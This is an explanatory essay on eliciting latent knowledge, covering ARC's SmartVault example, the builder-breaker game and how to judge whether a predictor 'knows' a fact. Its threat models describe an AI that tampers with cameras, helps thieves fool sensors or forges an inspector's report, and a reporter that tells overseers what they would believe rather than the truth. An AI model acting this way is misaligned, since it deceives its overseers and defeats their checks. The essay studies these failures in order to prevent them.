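# Eliciting latent knowledge from clear cases, without a definition of knowledge

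## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend.

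The problem comes from how engineers train these models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to lower its loss, a score of how bad its outputs are. A model that has to predict the future well will learn many facts along the way, but it outputs only predictions. Developers can also train it to answer questions, but then people have to grade the answers, and they can only grade answers they can check.

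"Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. A model can have latent knowledge without having better sensors than that person. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human. The human and the AI receive the same data, but the human can't interpret the raw laser points, so the AI may have a much better idea of an object's size and distance.

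### The vault

ARC uses a hypothetical example called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and contains a vast array of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators to stop a clever thief, and so has an AI operate them.

The AI's main part is the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate some of these forecast videos, and another model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage should get a high rating.

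The owner wanted an AI because most of the useful action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. But the ratings depend only on the footage, so a plan that stops the thief earns a high rating, and so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Scott Alexander, 2022) gives a crude example in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The human sees a safe diamond and approves, and training pushes the AI towards helping thieves tape photos to cameras. The AI is doing what its designers built it to do, which is to find footage that people like.

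The owner could install more cameras. ARC thinks this is sensible but not enough. A capable enough planner might defeat every sensor, and it could even incapacitate a human inspector and forge the inspector's report. An owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is also already in a bad position.

ARC would rather use the information inside the predictor. Suppose a plan involves tampering, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing the diamond after it has gone. It is hard to see how the predictor could get this right, over a long and intricate sequence of actions, without somehow representing the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on this information, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand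 how the theft worked.

### The reporter and the obvious way to train it

To get such answers, ARC imagines adding a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, but it produces answers to questions instead of video.

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use only questions that people can answer reliably. In the vault, developers could let a weak AI run the actuators, so that people can tell what happened from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI would sometimes tamper with the camera, but clumsily, and people would record the tampering in their labels. The developers would then hope that the reporter keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

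Christiano described the same method some months earlier in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), using the example of an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants to hear about the merger. It is reasonable to hope the method works, because the AI already has a picture of the situation. There may be a simple way to put that picture into words, and if so, training could well find it.

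### Two reporters with the same score

To see how the method could fail, ARC supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a rule that gives the probability of each variable's values given the values of the variables pointing to it. A variable can be anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and the planned actions, computes the probabilities of the other variables' values, and uses those probabilities to predict the later footage. ARC supposes that humans also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables.

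ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which computes the values of the human's variables from the values of the predictor's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and looks up which of the human's values that point falls under.

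The human simulator uses only the forecast video and the actions to work out what a human would conclude from seeing them.

H(x) is the answer a human gives in situation x, and T(x) is the direct translator's answer. Humans wrote the labels, so a reporter R's training loss is the average of ℓ(R(x), H(x)) over the training situations, where ℓ measures how far an answer is from the label. The human simulator outputs H(x), so it gets the lowest possible loss. If the humans and the predictor were both right about every training situation, then T(x) = H(x) in all of them and the direct translator gets the same loss. The human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator if the humans made even one mistake that the direct translator avoids.

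The two part company once the footage misleads people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) has a pair of cases, with the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

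The lower case cannot appear in the training data with a correct label, because the people doing the labelling would write "yes".

Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules. For instance, a reporter could answer correctly until 2022 and say "banana" from then on. ARC sets such cases aside because it thinks regularisation (the standard techniques that steer training away from needlessly complicated models) would probably deal with them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss. As Christiano pointed out in *A naive alignment strategy*, an AI whose work already requires it to predict people can reuse that machinery to answer as they would, while translating its own model of the world into words may take new machinery. The direct translator might still be simpler, because it needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to words, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model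 of human reasoning. But that mapping grows as the predictor gets larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

ARC suspected early on that better training data could not solve this problem. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of this for training methods that judge a model only by its behaviour, and so cannot choose between two models that both do as well as possible in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, any such method may produce an "evaluation simulator", which generalises the human simulator to any sort of evaluator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and a model can learn their pattern, every fully capable model is an evaluation simulator. The result for perfect feedback does not give the probability of getting an evaluation simulator, and it does not rule out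 methods that look at how a model computes its answers.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on this hope. It tested several ways of drawing true answers out of language models. In one test, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on easy labelled statements about which number is larger. They then used it to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. One solution, chosen at random, had an irrelevant feature: a character in the prompt agreed with it, or it had extra punctuation, or it was in the wrong tense. Results were worse for the features that stood out most to the model, and the character's agreement stood out most. No method they tried was reliable across their tests. So a probe trained on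 easy questions can fail on hard ones because of an irrelevant feature, at least in the fairly small Llama models they used. I wouldn't call the probe a human simulator, though, since nobody showed that it had picked up a model of what people believe.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC does most of its research on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. One person can play both. A round goes as follows, with the vault as the example:

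1. The builder proposes a training method, such as training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which the method might fail. Here, the predictor and the humans reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder says which reporter training ought to produce in that situation: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead: the human simulator.
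5. The builder may now attack the scenario. The builder can ask for more detail, look for a contradiction in it, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the attack succeeds, the breaker must think of another situation. If it fails, the builder needs a new method, though ARC often lets the builder revise the desired reporter first. To win, the breaker must argue that the model gave a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better.

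ARC's contest in early 2022 produced many more rounds. Some entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer in both rows of the table above, and proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that would fit the footage. Its answers vary but are unrelated to the diamond. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, mostly for methods that forced the breaker to assume something new.

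Step 5 matters because without it the breaker could win with an impossible or contradictory counterexample. The contest rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* let an entrant either handle the known counterexamples or argue that some of their features are impossible or contradict one another. Christiano describes such an attack in *My research methodology* (2021). His story about an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms turned out to be inconsistent, because the simulated world would have to include the computer running the simulation, and no computer can simulate itself in that much detail. Christiano then changed the story so that the AI handles some parts of the world by rough rules but still uses concepts foreign to humans, and the same difficulty came back.

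The builder is not allowed to reply that the scenario is unlikely. In a comment under the same post, Christiano treats a failure story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". ARC concedes that no real network will reason by tidy inference in one large Bayes net, but a method still has to handle such a predictor because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. ARC also thinks it would be odd for a method to work on a messy predictor and fail on a tidy one. A builder who thinks the simplification has left out something important can say what it is and demand a scenario that includes it.

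### Why one possible failure is enough

ARC has two main reasons for setting such a severe standard. The first is its fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. ARC therefore wants a method that works however large models grow and whatever they learn.

The other reason is speed. Holden Karnofsky, in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), worries that theorists in a young field can spend years on insights that only seem important. If one conceivable failure is enough to reject an idea, researchers can go through many ideas quickly and tell when they have failed. They can also work with toy cases, because a method that must always work must work in those cases too.

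The standard may be impossible to meet. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50%. ARC says that the failures it describes may or may not come up in practice. A counterexample therefore shows that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often a real model trained that way would turn out to be a human simulator.

### What "knows" means

In its statement of the problem, ARC asks for a model that runs about as fast as the original and does about as well at the original task, both of which engineers can measure. It also asks that the model never answer a question with something it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer. ARC itself puts "knows" in quotation marks. It has no formal definition of the word and doesn't expect one until somebody has solved the problem.

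Friedl and colleagues base their theorems on stipulated definitions. They represent a model's beliefs as a causal model of the world, and count an answer as honest if it is the most probable answer under that causal model. They note that philosophers have no generally accepted theory of knowledge, and use the word in its everyday sense. This is enough for a proof, but to apply it to a real network, someone would still have to identify which part of the computation is the causal model. The proof also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it does not cover the case that worries ARC most, where the predictor's concepts are unlike ours.

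In the hacked camera example, the breaker says the predictor knew the diamond was gone because it predicted everything the camera would show. The builder replies that the predictor didn't know this and had only learned which footage tends to follow which actions. The result of the game depends on who is right, but the rules don't include a definition of knowledge that would settle the disagreement.

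## What counts as a failure when knowledge is left undefined

ARC avoids the argument about the hacked camera without defining knowledge. It tells the breaker to find a case in which nobody would disagree about what the AI knows. A method fails only if it goes wrong in such a case.

### The formal goal

Christiano and colleagues start with an "unaligned benchmark", which consists of a model M, a loss L(M), and an optimisation algorithm that adjusts M to make the loss small. M could predict video, label images, or choose actions to earn a reward. Solving ELK for M requires a modified model, M+, and a way to train it that uses about as much computation as training M. M+ takes the same inputs as M and produces the same outputs, and can then answer a question in ordinary language. The method might minimise a new loss from the start, or train M first and then fine-tune it to answer questions.

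The limits on speed and loss keep M+ competitive with M, so developers have little reason to go back to M, which can't answer questions. The main requirement is that, when asked a question Q, M+ gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than another answer A′.

This requirement forbids only one kind of error, so M+ may still be ignorant or mistaken. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake so good that the predictor misses the swap. M+ then answers that the diamond is in the room, and ARC doesn't count this against the method, because the direct translator would have given the same answer. The word "unambiguously" also means that the method hasn't yet failed if reasonable people could disagree about whether M+ knew that A′ was better.

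A method fails if, in some possible situation x, M+ answers a question Q with A while unambiguously knowing that another answer A′ is better. Since ARC works in the worst case, one such combination of x, Q and A′ is enough for the method to fail.

### What the breaker has to show

In the research game, the breaker has to argue for three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that helps to pin down the meaning of the words.
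- The model's answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question is about something concrete that people easily understand, and that the situation is a central example of its kind.
- The model knows that its answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event and also denies that the event happened.

Each condition rules out an excuse the builder could give. A model that took "diamond" to include convincing copies would give a true answer to a different question. If the answer isn't clearly wrong, there may be no error to explain. And a model that doesn't know its answer is wrong has simply made a mistake.

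ARC's example is a plan in which the SmartVault replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor relies on this replacement to forecast that the camera will show a diamond, so ARC concludes that it very likely understands that the real diamond is not in the room. The right answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" is clearly no, because another object has taken the diamond's place. If the predictor can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room", it should know how to answer the question.

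The word "because" matters, since a predictor might forecast a diamond on the screen only because earlier footage showed one, which would be no evidence that it knew about the fake. The kind of swap matters too. ARC treats a quick exchange, after which the thief runs off with the diamond, as a central example of undetectable robbery. It would not say the same of replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.

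An answer can be unambiguous even if nobody in the story could check it. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, says that a case still counts when the thief uses technology no human could follow, as long as people can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

Ramana Kumar, a commenter there, found this hard to accept. Kumar argued that if no set of observations would let a person detect the diamond, that seems the same as ambiguity about whether the diamond is there. A reply on the report's behalf admits to having no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but says examples are easy to construct. One can imagine a simple toy universe and work out exactly which of its features lead people to believe that a diamond is present. One can then say whether a given situation has those features, even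 if nobody in that universe could ever find out.

This also explains how people can judge cases designed to fool people. The vault's owner sees only the footage, but the judges read the breaker's description, which includes the diamond's location and how the predictor reached its forecast.

### Human judgment as the arbiter

If the builder and breaker disagree about whether the model knew, no rule settles the disagreement. ARC says that for now "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment", and it calls this unsatisfying. It lists seven features that together strongly suggest knowledge, but it doesn't offer them as a definition, so the builder could still argue that the model didn't really know even if the breaker described a case with all seven.

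ARC limits the role of opinion by requiring players to be able to make any proposal or counterexample more precise on request. It compares its usual vagueness to that of a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting that someone could write it out in full. If the breaker tries to fill in a vague counterexample and can't, ARC takes this as a sign that it relied too much on its intuitions. More detail helps the judges, but they still have to look at the mechanism and decide whether it amounts to knowing.

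Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected to how much this approach trusts people. Steiner worried about assuming, until something goes wrong, that humans are competent at every judgment of interest, but did not object to picking out some judgments that humans are basically competent to make and eliciting the knowledge relevant to those. What counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people happen to model the world, and a strong optimiser may find the situations where those details matter. Steiner was talking about the questions people put to the model, but the same worry applies to judgments about what the model knows.

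The authors' reply to Kumar partly answers this. They feel much more comfortable using their definitions to decide whether a particular counterexample works than they would be presenting them as formal definitions. A judge in the game only needs to be right about the case at hand. Steiner's worry matters most when researchers move from judging a few chosen cases to trusting a reporter's answers everywhere.

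### Why ARC postpones a definition

ARC leaves knowledge undefined mainly because a definition wouldn't yet change which cases count as failures. When the footage misleads people, the human simulator gets even the simplest question wrong, no matter how well the predictor understands the world and human language.

More elaborate methods fail just as plainly. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. The labels are now correct even in cases that would deceive an observer, so a reporter that copies the observer's beliefs does badly in training. But another bad reporter does well, because it makes the best inferences it can using human concepts and so can spot any trick a human operator would think of. Later, a stronger AI might hack the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows, corrupting the camera's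 memory under conditions that look harmless. The predictor forecasts the false picture that results, and the reporter answers that nobody tampered with the camera, which the players can call a failure without a theory of knowledge.

ARC expects that as methods improve, it will get harder to judge whether they have failed. People might eventually think that some of a method's answers may be mistakes, but find none that is definitely a failure. ARC thinks a method this good would already be significant progress, and that the debate about what the model "really knows" can wait until then.

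ARC expects a definition of knowledge to come only with a solution to ELK, which fits its view that it is hard even to say what one wants from a solution without a concrete situation that needs one. Its discussion of interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, suggests another reason the definition and the solution might come together. To define what a predictor knows, a researcher would have to say which reading of its internals is right. ARC can't yet do this precisely. Roughly, it wants the direct translator to go from the predictor's variables to reality and from reality to the human's variables. If researchers could fully specify the checks that separate a right reading from a wrong one, they could train a reporter with those checks as its loss. That would be a plausible solution to ELK, so a good enough definition may be nearly as hard to find as the solution.

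Another risk is getting stuck in philosophy. ARC suspects that many questions in alignment theory are subtly mis-posed, and it wants something that can serve the purpose of an experiment or a proof. It reports that players in its game very rarely end up with a confusing philosophical question about whether a strategy "really solves the problem". This is partly because they set aside disputed cases. The approach is useful only if the remaining cases can still show that methods people believe in fail. When ARC wrote its report, it had a clear counterexample to nearly every method it discussed, though it was less sure about a few that penalise computation or inconsistent answers.

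Handling the clear cases may also be most of what safety requires. Christiano argued in a talk that a method for eliciting knowledge would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in "straightforward" cases, where people can be fairly sure what the model knows and can easily put it into words. One reason, given in the ELK report, is that if the future is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy. If that becomes a matter of interpretation, something has already gone wrong, and an overseer can reject the plan without settling the question.

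The Alignment Research Center admits that this policy could turn out to be a mistake. In the discussion of its report, it accepts that precise definitions might help people find a solution, even if people can reject the current proposals without them, and that its counterexamples may have problems it hasn't recognised. Christiano told the researcher Abram Demski that the lack of a definition is the main way ELK is not well defined, and that this causes more trouble for proofs that a method works, or that no method can, than for counterexamples.

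### The cases that all definitions share

ARC doesn't state the general logic of this, but sets make it easy to state. Let D be the set of acceptable definitions of "knows". For a definition d in D, let K(d) be the set of cases in which, according to d, the model knows the right answer. Let E be the set of cases in which a method produces a reporter that gives a wrong answer. The method fails under d if E and K(d) have a case in common.

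The core, C, is the set of cases that belong to K(d) for every acceptable definition d in D. If E contains even one case from C, the method fails under every acceptable definition, so the judges can reject it without choosing between definitions.

Unlike failure, success on the core C doesn't carry over to every definition. If E contains nothing from C, the method passes under any definition d for which K(d) is exactly C. But if K(d) also includes cases outside C, E might contain one of them, and the method would then fail under d.

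For example, suppose there are only two acceptable definitions of knowledge. Under the broad definition, a model knows a fact if somebody with enough time could work it out from the model's internal state. Under the narrow definition, the model must also have used the fact to make its prediction.

| Case | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The predictor works through the theft step by step and forecasts the false footage that results | Knows the diamond is gone | Knows the diamond is gone |
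| The predictor represents the thief's route and the time a door locks, which together imply that the thief is trapped, but it never combines them because no camera covers that corridor | Knows the thief is trapped | Doesn't know |
| The thief tosses a coin, and nothing in the predictor depends on how it lands | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |

Only the case in the top row is in the core. A reporter that answers "the diamond is safe" in that case fails under both definitions. Another reporter might get the diamond right but wrongly answer that the thief got away. It passes under the narrow definition and fails under the broad one, and the core doesn't determine which verdict to accept.

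In this example, every case that meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one, so passing throughout the core is the same as passing under the narrow definition. In real disagreements, each definition may cover some cases that the other leaves out. The core is then smaller than the set of cases under either definition, and a method that passes throughout the core might still fail under both.

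The argument assumes that the core isn't empty, and each definition that people add to D can only shrink it. Somebody might hold that only conscious beings know anything and that no predictor is conscious. If D includes that definition, the core has no cases left and every method succeeds, including one that trains the reporter to answer "yes" to everything, though the vault's owner would still lose the diamond. So whatever its merits in philosophy, the definition is no use for this problem, and "acceptable" has to mean acceptable for getting useful answers out of a model. That seems reasonable, but it means people use their judgment about clear cases to decide which definitions to allow.

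The verdict can hold for some methods even when the core is empty. For example, the human simulator goes wrong in every case where the footage would mislead a person. To show that it fails under a definition d, the breaker needs only one of those cases to be in K(d), and it can be a different case for each definition. A case shared by all the definitions matters more when a method rarely goes wrong.

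The argument also assumes that judges can recognise a core case. If they overlook one, a bad method survives until the breaker finds another. If they mistake a disputable case for a core one, they may reject a method that works under a good definition of knowledge. Agreement among the judges is some protection, but they may all share a bad intuition, or the description of the case may contain a hidden contradiction, as Christiano's story about simulating every atom in the world did. ARC's demand for more detail should catch hidden contradictions, but it is less clear that it would catch a shared bad intuition.

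### Recognising examples without a definition

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether people can recognise examples of something they can't define. ARC doesn't cite this debate in its discussion of knowledge, but it needs an answer to the same question.

In several of Plato's early dialogues, Socrates asks people to define a virtue and finds fault with every definition they offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, he seems to assume that one must know what reverence is before one can know that any particular action is reverent. Peter Geach attacked this assumption in 1966 and named it the Socratic fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes two propositions that Geach found in Plato: that to know you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to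 give a general criterion for it, and that giving examples is no use for arriving at the term's meaning. Together, these propositions leave no way to start looking for a definition. Geach replied that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use to express that knowledge.

Geach did require that the people in a discussion agree either on some examples or on a criterion, because otherwise they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word. ARC's players meet this condition in the fake diamond case, where they agree on the example but have no criterion. They may agree on neither in the bare story of the hacked camera, and Geach would expect any benefit from arguing about it to be accidental.

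Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no text that unequivocally commits him to it, and suggests a charitable reading on which only expert knowledge requires definitions. Wolfsdorf thinks Plato did mean to commit Socrates to it. He also describes other scholars' middle position, that people need a definition only for borderline or controversial cases. ARC's policy is close to this position, but doesn't depend on whether the position is the right reading of Plato.

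The main objection to Geach is that there is no fallacy. Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, argues that Plato used "know" in a demanding sense, in which a person who knows something must be able to explain it. People without a definition can still use examples to look for one, but they can't know that the examples are genuine. If knowledge does require this ability to explain, ARC's judges don't know that the predictor knew about the fake diamond and only have a well-supported opinion. That is probably good enough for deciding which research ideas to drop, where an error means losing a good idea for a while. It would be a weaker basis for certifying that a deployed system is honest.

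The same dispute arises over the word "knowledge" itself. *Examples in Epistemology* (Burnyeat, 1977) discusses Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates asks what knowledge is and Theaetetus answers with examples such as geometry and cobbling. Socrates complains that a list of kinds doesn't help. Geach thought the examples were useful because they were enough to dismiss a later proposal in the dialogue, that knowledge is sense perception. ARC uses examples in much the same way, but to rule out training methods rather than definitions.

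Burnyeat also considers whether it would be enough to know that some examples in a range are genuine without knowing which. The argument that the human simulator fails even if the core is empty relies on something like this. Burnyeat answers that such knowledge would itself have to rest on a general principle about examples and definitions, so the argument doesn't entirely escape the difficulty.

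Roderick Chisholm dealt with a more general form of the puzzle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* presents it as two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know something. Each seems to need an answer to the other first. A particularist starts from particular cases of knowledge and works towards a criterion, while a methodist starts from a criterion and uses it to sort the cases. A sceptic thinks neither can get started. Chisholm chose particularism. He thought a methodist's criterion would be broad and arbitrary, and that the empiricist one he examined would rule out many things people plainly know.

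Chisholm's positive argument was that "we do know many things, after all". Robert Amico objected that this assumes what Chisholm had to prove. Chisholm admitted that particularism begs the question, but he thought that the alternatives do too and that particularism at least lets philosophers make progress. ARC defends its own practice on similar grounds, saying that it can test ideas quickly. ARC's examples are also open to revision, because the builder can attack any counterexample and the breaker may have to withdraw it. This brings ARC closer to reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their starting beliefs until they fit together as well as possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this method among the later responses to the problem.

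Chisholm could start from examples of things people know, since hardly anyone outside philosophy denies that people know things. ARC can't take its clear cases from ordinary life, because a critic could accept all of Chisholm's examples and still deny that a predictor knows anything. The breaker therefore has to describe a predictor's internals in enough detail that the critic can no longer dispute that the predictor knows something.

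## Building a case in which the predictor clearly knows

Christiano and colleagues list seven features for the breaker to build into such a case. These features add detail to the three conditions that a counterexample has to meet. As before, the model answers a question Q with A in a situation x, although another answer A′ is better. Let Z be the thing in the world that Q is about. In the fake diamond example, Z is whether the real diamond is in the room, A is "yes" and A′ is "no".

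### The question and the two answers

Q has to be about something real in the world, and its meaning has to be plain, as in "Is the diamond in the room?" The question "Is the AI lying?" doesn't qualify, because people could argue about what counts as a lie from an AI. The meaning has to be plain in the training examples too. If the labellers had written "yes" whenever the pedestal's alarm was silent, without looking for the diamond, the builder could say that the model had learned a question about the alarm and answered it correctly.

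In their proofs, Friedl and colleagues give every variable in the world a unique name and let a question consist of such a name, so a question can't refer to the wrong thing. A breaker can't assume this and has to describe a question that the model clearly understands.

The answers A and A′ have to be very different. If the model's answer is 10.1 carats for a diamond that weighs 10.2, the builder can attribute the difference to the scales. ARC wants the gap between two estimates to be large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity and any vagueness in its definition.

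Probabilistic answers are harder to judge. If the reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it does stay, the answer may still have been right, since things with a 10% chance sometimes happen. ARC's more detailed model of the predictor avoids this problem. In that model, the predictor first draws one definite possible world at random and then produces the video from it. The reporter answers questions about that world, where the diamond either is in the room or isn't.

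Z must also have observable effects that people roughly understand. A diamond sparkles, scratches glass and stays where somebody left it, so people have a firm idea of what it means for one to be there. This requirement excludes questions about things that people don't understand at all. Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* gives an example in which the AI's model of the world includes bacteria and the humans' model doesn't. The humans can ask whether Alice is sick, because they know what sick people are like, but they can't ask about the bacteria, so the AI can't give a wrong answer about them.

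It is enough for people to know what a diamond ordinarily does. They don't have to understand everything else that affects what they see, such as the thief's methods.

The breaker also has to establish the model's command of language. ARC asks that the model understand everything relevant about how people use the words in Q, including what they would say about how a diamond's presence shows up on camera. The model should also answer Q correctly whenever people can tell the right answer, at least if training rewards it for doing so. For instance, it should answer "no" if the thief pockets the diamond in full view of the camera. A builder who claims that the model never learned what "diamond" means would then have to explain why it answers incorrectly only when the footage misleads people.

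### What the predictor does with the fact

A model can meet all of these requirements and still not know about the theft. The rest of ARC's list is about the predictor's computation.

Z has to be relevant to the loss, meaning that the best output depends on Z and that a different Z would greatly change how the losses of different outputs compare. This excludes facts that don't help the predictor lower its loss, such as how the thief's coin landed in the earlier example. Training never rewarded the predictor for working that out, so there is no reason to think it did.

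The predictor's computation must also have a feature that robustly correlates with Z, and this correlation must be what lowers the loss. For example, a number inside the predictor might be high when a replica is on the pedestal and low when the real diamond is, and the predictor might use that number to forecast how light will fall on the stone.

The word "robustly" excludes a match that holds only while nothing unusual happens. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. One day the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. If a number inside the AI merely copies the gauge, it stops matching the wind when the gauge jams. A number that the AI computes from all the measurements, and that still roughly matches the wind afterwards, is a much better candidate for knowledge of the wind.

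The causal requirement excludes information that is present in the predictor but doesn't affect its behaviour. Philosophers and scientists use "representation" in stronger and weaker senses. In the weakest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the state affects behaviour. Your heart rate, for example, represents how excited you are. If this were enough for knowledge, a predictor would know about a theft as soon as it received the planned actions that cause the theft as input, even if it did nothing with them.

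*Representation in large language models* (2025) is stricter, requiring that the system be able to use the information in a way that fits its content. A map of Toronto meets this condition if its owner can navigate by it, but not if the owner can only use it to soak up spilled milk. ARC's feature is stricter still, because the predictor must actually use the information and get a lower loss as a result.

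A predictor that usually tracks replicas might still miss one. ARC therefore requires that the model's output on the particular input x get a significantly lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would in a counterfactual world where A is the better answer. The same internal feature that tracks Z must be the reason for this difference.

ARC says only that the world used for comparison should be "some kind of counterfactual". For the replica case, a natural choice is a world in which the thief's plan failed and the real diamond stayed on its pedestal, while the predictor's forecast is the same as before. If the replica matched the diamond in every pixel of the footage, the forecast would score equally well in both worlds. The breaker therefore needs a replica that convinces people but looks different from the diamond somewhere in the footage.

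### Evidence of knowledge, without a definition

ARC claims that a case which clearly has all seven features is compelling evidence against a training method. It doesn't claim that knowledge requires those features. In the earlier example, a thief is trapped in a corridor that no camera covers. Whether the thief is trapped doesn't affect the loss, so the case lacks some of the features. But on the broad definition of knowledge, the predictor still knows that the thief is trapped. ARC can set this case aside without denying that it involves knowledge, because the breaker needs only one good case.

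ARC also admits that it doesn't know how to define the features precisely or test for them in an arbitrary situation. This is a serious problem for anyone studying a real network, but less serious on paper, where the breaker stipulates how the predictor works. The players only have to agree that a predictor could have an internal feature that tracks the replica, and don't have to detect it.

In the exchange with Abram Demski, Christiano gave a shorter working criterion, under which a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. This is roughly equivalent to the features about the predictor's computation, and does not address whether the model understands the question. It is also close to the narrow definition from the earlier example, which required the predictor to have used the fact.

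The criterion doesn't require self-knowledge, since a model's behaviour might depend on an estimate of X even if nothing in the model represents that dependence. The criterion may also keep the reporter's job manageable, because it counts only what the predictor uses. Christiano sees some hope that the reporter needn't be more complex than the part of the predictor that uses that knowledge, plus an allowance for the human's model of the world. If knowledge included everything that somebody could infer from the predictor's internal state, the reporter might have to work out consequences that the predictor never computed.

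### A replica that glints

A made-up example, not one of ARC's, shows how to compare the losses. A thief swaps the diamond for a glass replica. When a lamp comes on later, the replica glints faintly. The people watching the footage miss the glint and believe the diamond is still there. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the replica always glints and the real diamond never does.

The predictor assigns the glint a probability p based on the earlier footage and the planned actions. Its loss on this detail, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. If the replica is on the pedestal, there is a glint and the loss is −ln p. If the real diamond is on the pedestal, there is no glint and the loss is −ln(1 − p).

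| Probability given to the glint | Loss if the replica is there | Loss if the real diamond is there | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Suppose the replica is there and the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room. If p is 0.98, this answer is hard to excuse, because the predictor's forecast scores very well in the real world and would have scored very badly if the answer were true. If p is 0.6, the forecast still favours the replica, but the builder can fairly say that the predictor only suspected a swap. If p is 0.5, the forecast scores the same either way, so it gives no evidence that the predictor knew anything.

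The difference between the two losses is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds the predictor gave to a glint. These odds are 49 to 1 in the top row, 3 to 2 in the middle row and even in the last. As p falls to 0.5, the evidence that the predictor knows weakens gradually, with no threshold at which knowledge stops. A breaker who can choose p should therefore choose a value like 0.98.

Adding glints doesn't necessarily make a weak case stronger. Suppose the lamp comes on ten times, and the predictor gives a 60% chance that the stone is a replica. It gives 60% to footage with ten glints and 40% to footage with none. The losses are still 0.51 and 0.92, because all ten glints depend on the same uncertain fact.

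You also can't tell from the numbers for one input where the forecast came from. A predictor might give the glint a probability of 0.98 whatever is on the pedestal. When a replica is there, the predictor's losses are those in the top row, even though it knows nothing about replicas. This is why ARC wants the low loss to come from a feature that tracks Z.

If half of the inputs have a replica, the predictor that always outputs 0.98 has an average loss of 1.97 nats, and one that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A predictor that outputs 0.98 when there is a replica and 0.02 when there isn't has an average loss of 0.02. So training would push the predictor away from the constant forecast and towards telling the two stones apart, although a predictor that relies on a shortcut might get the same low loss.

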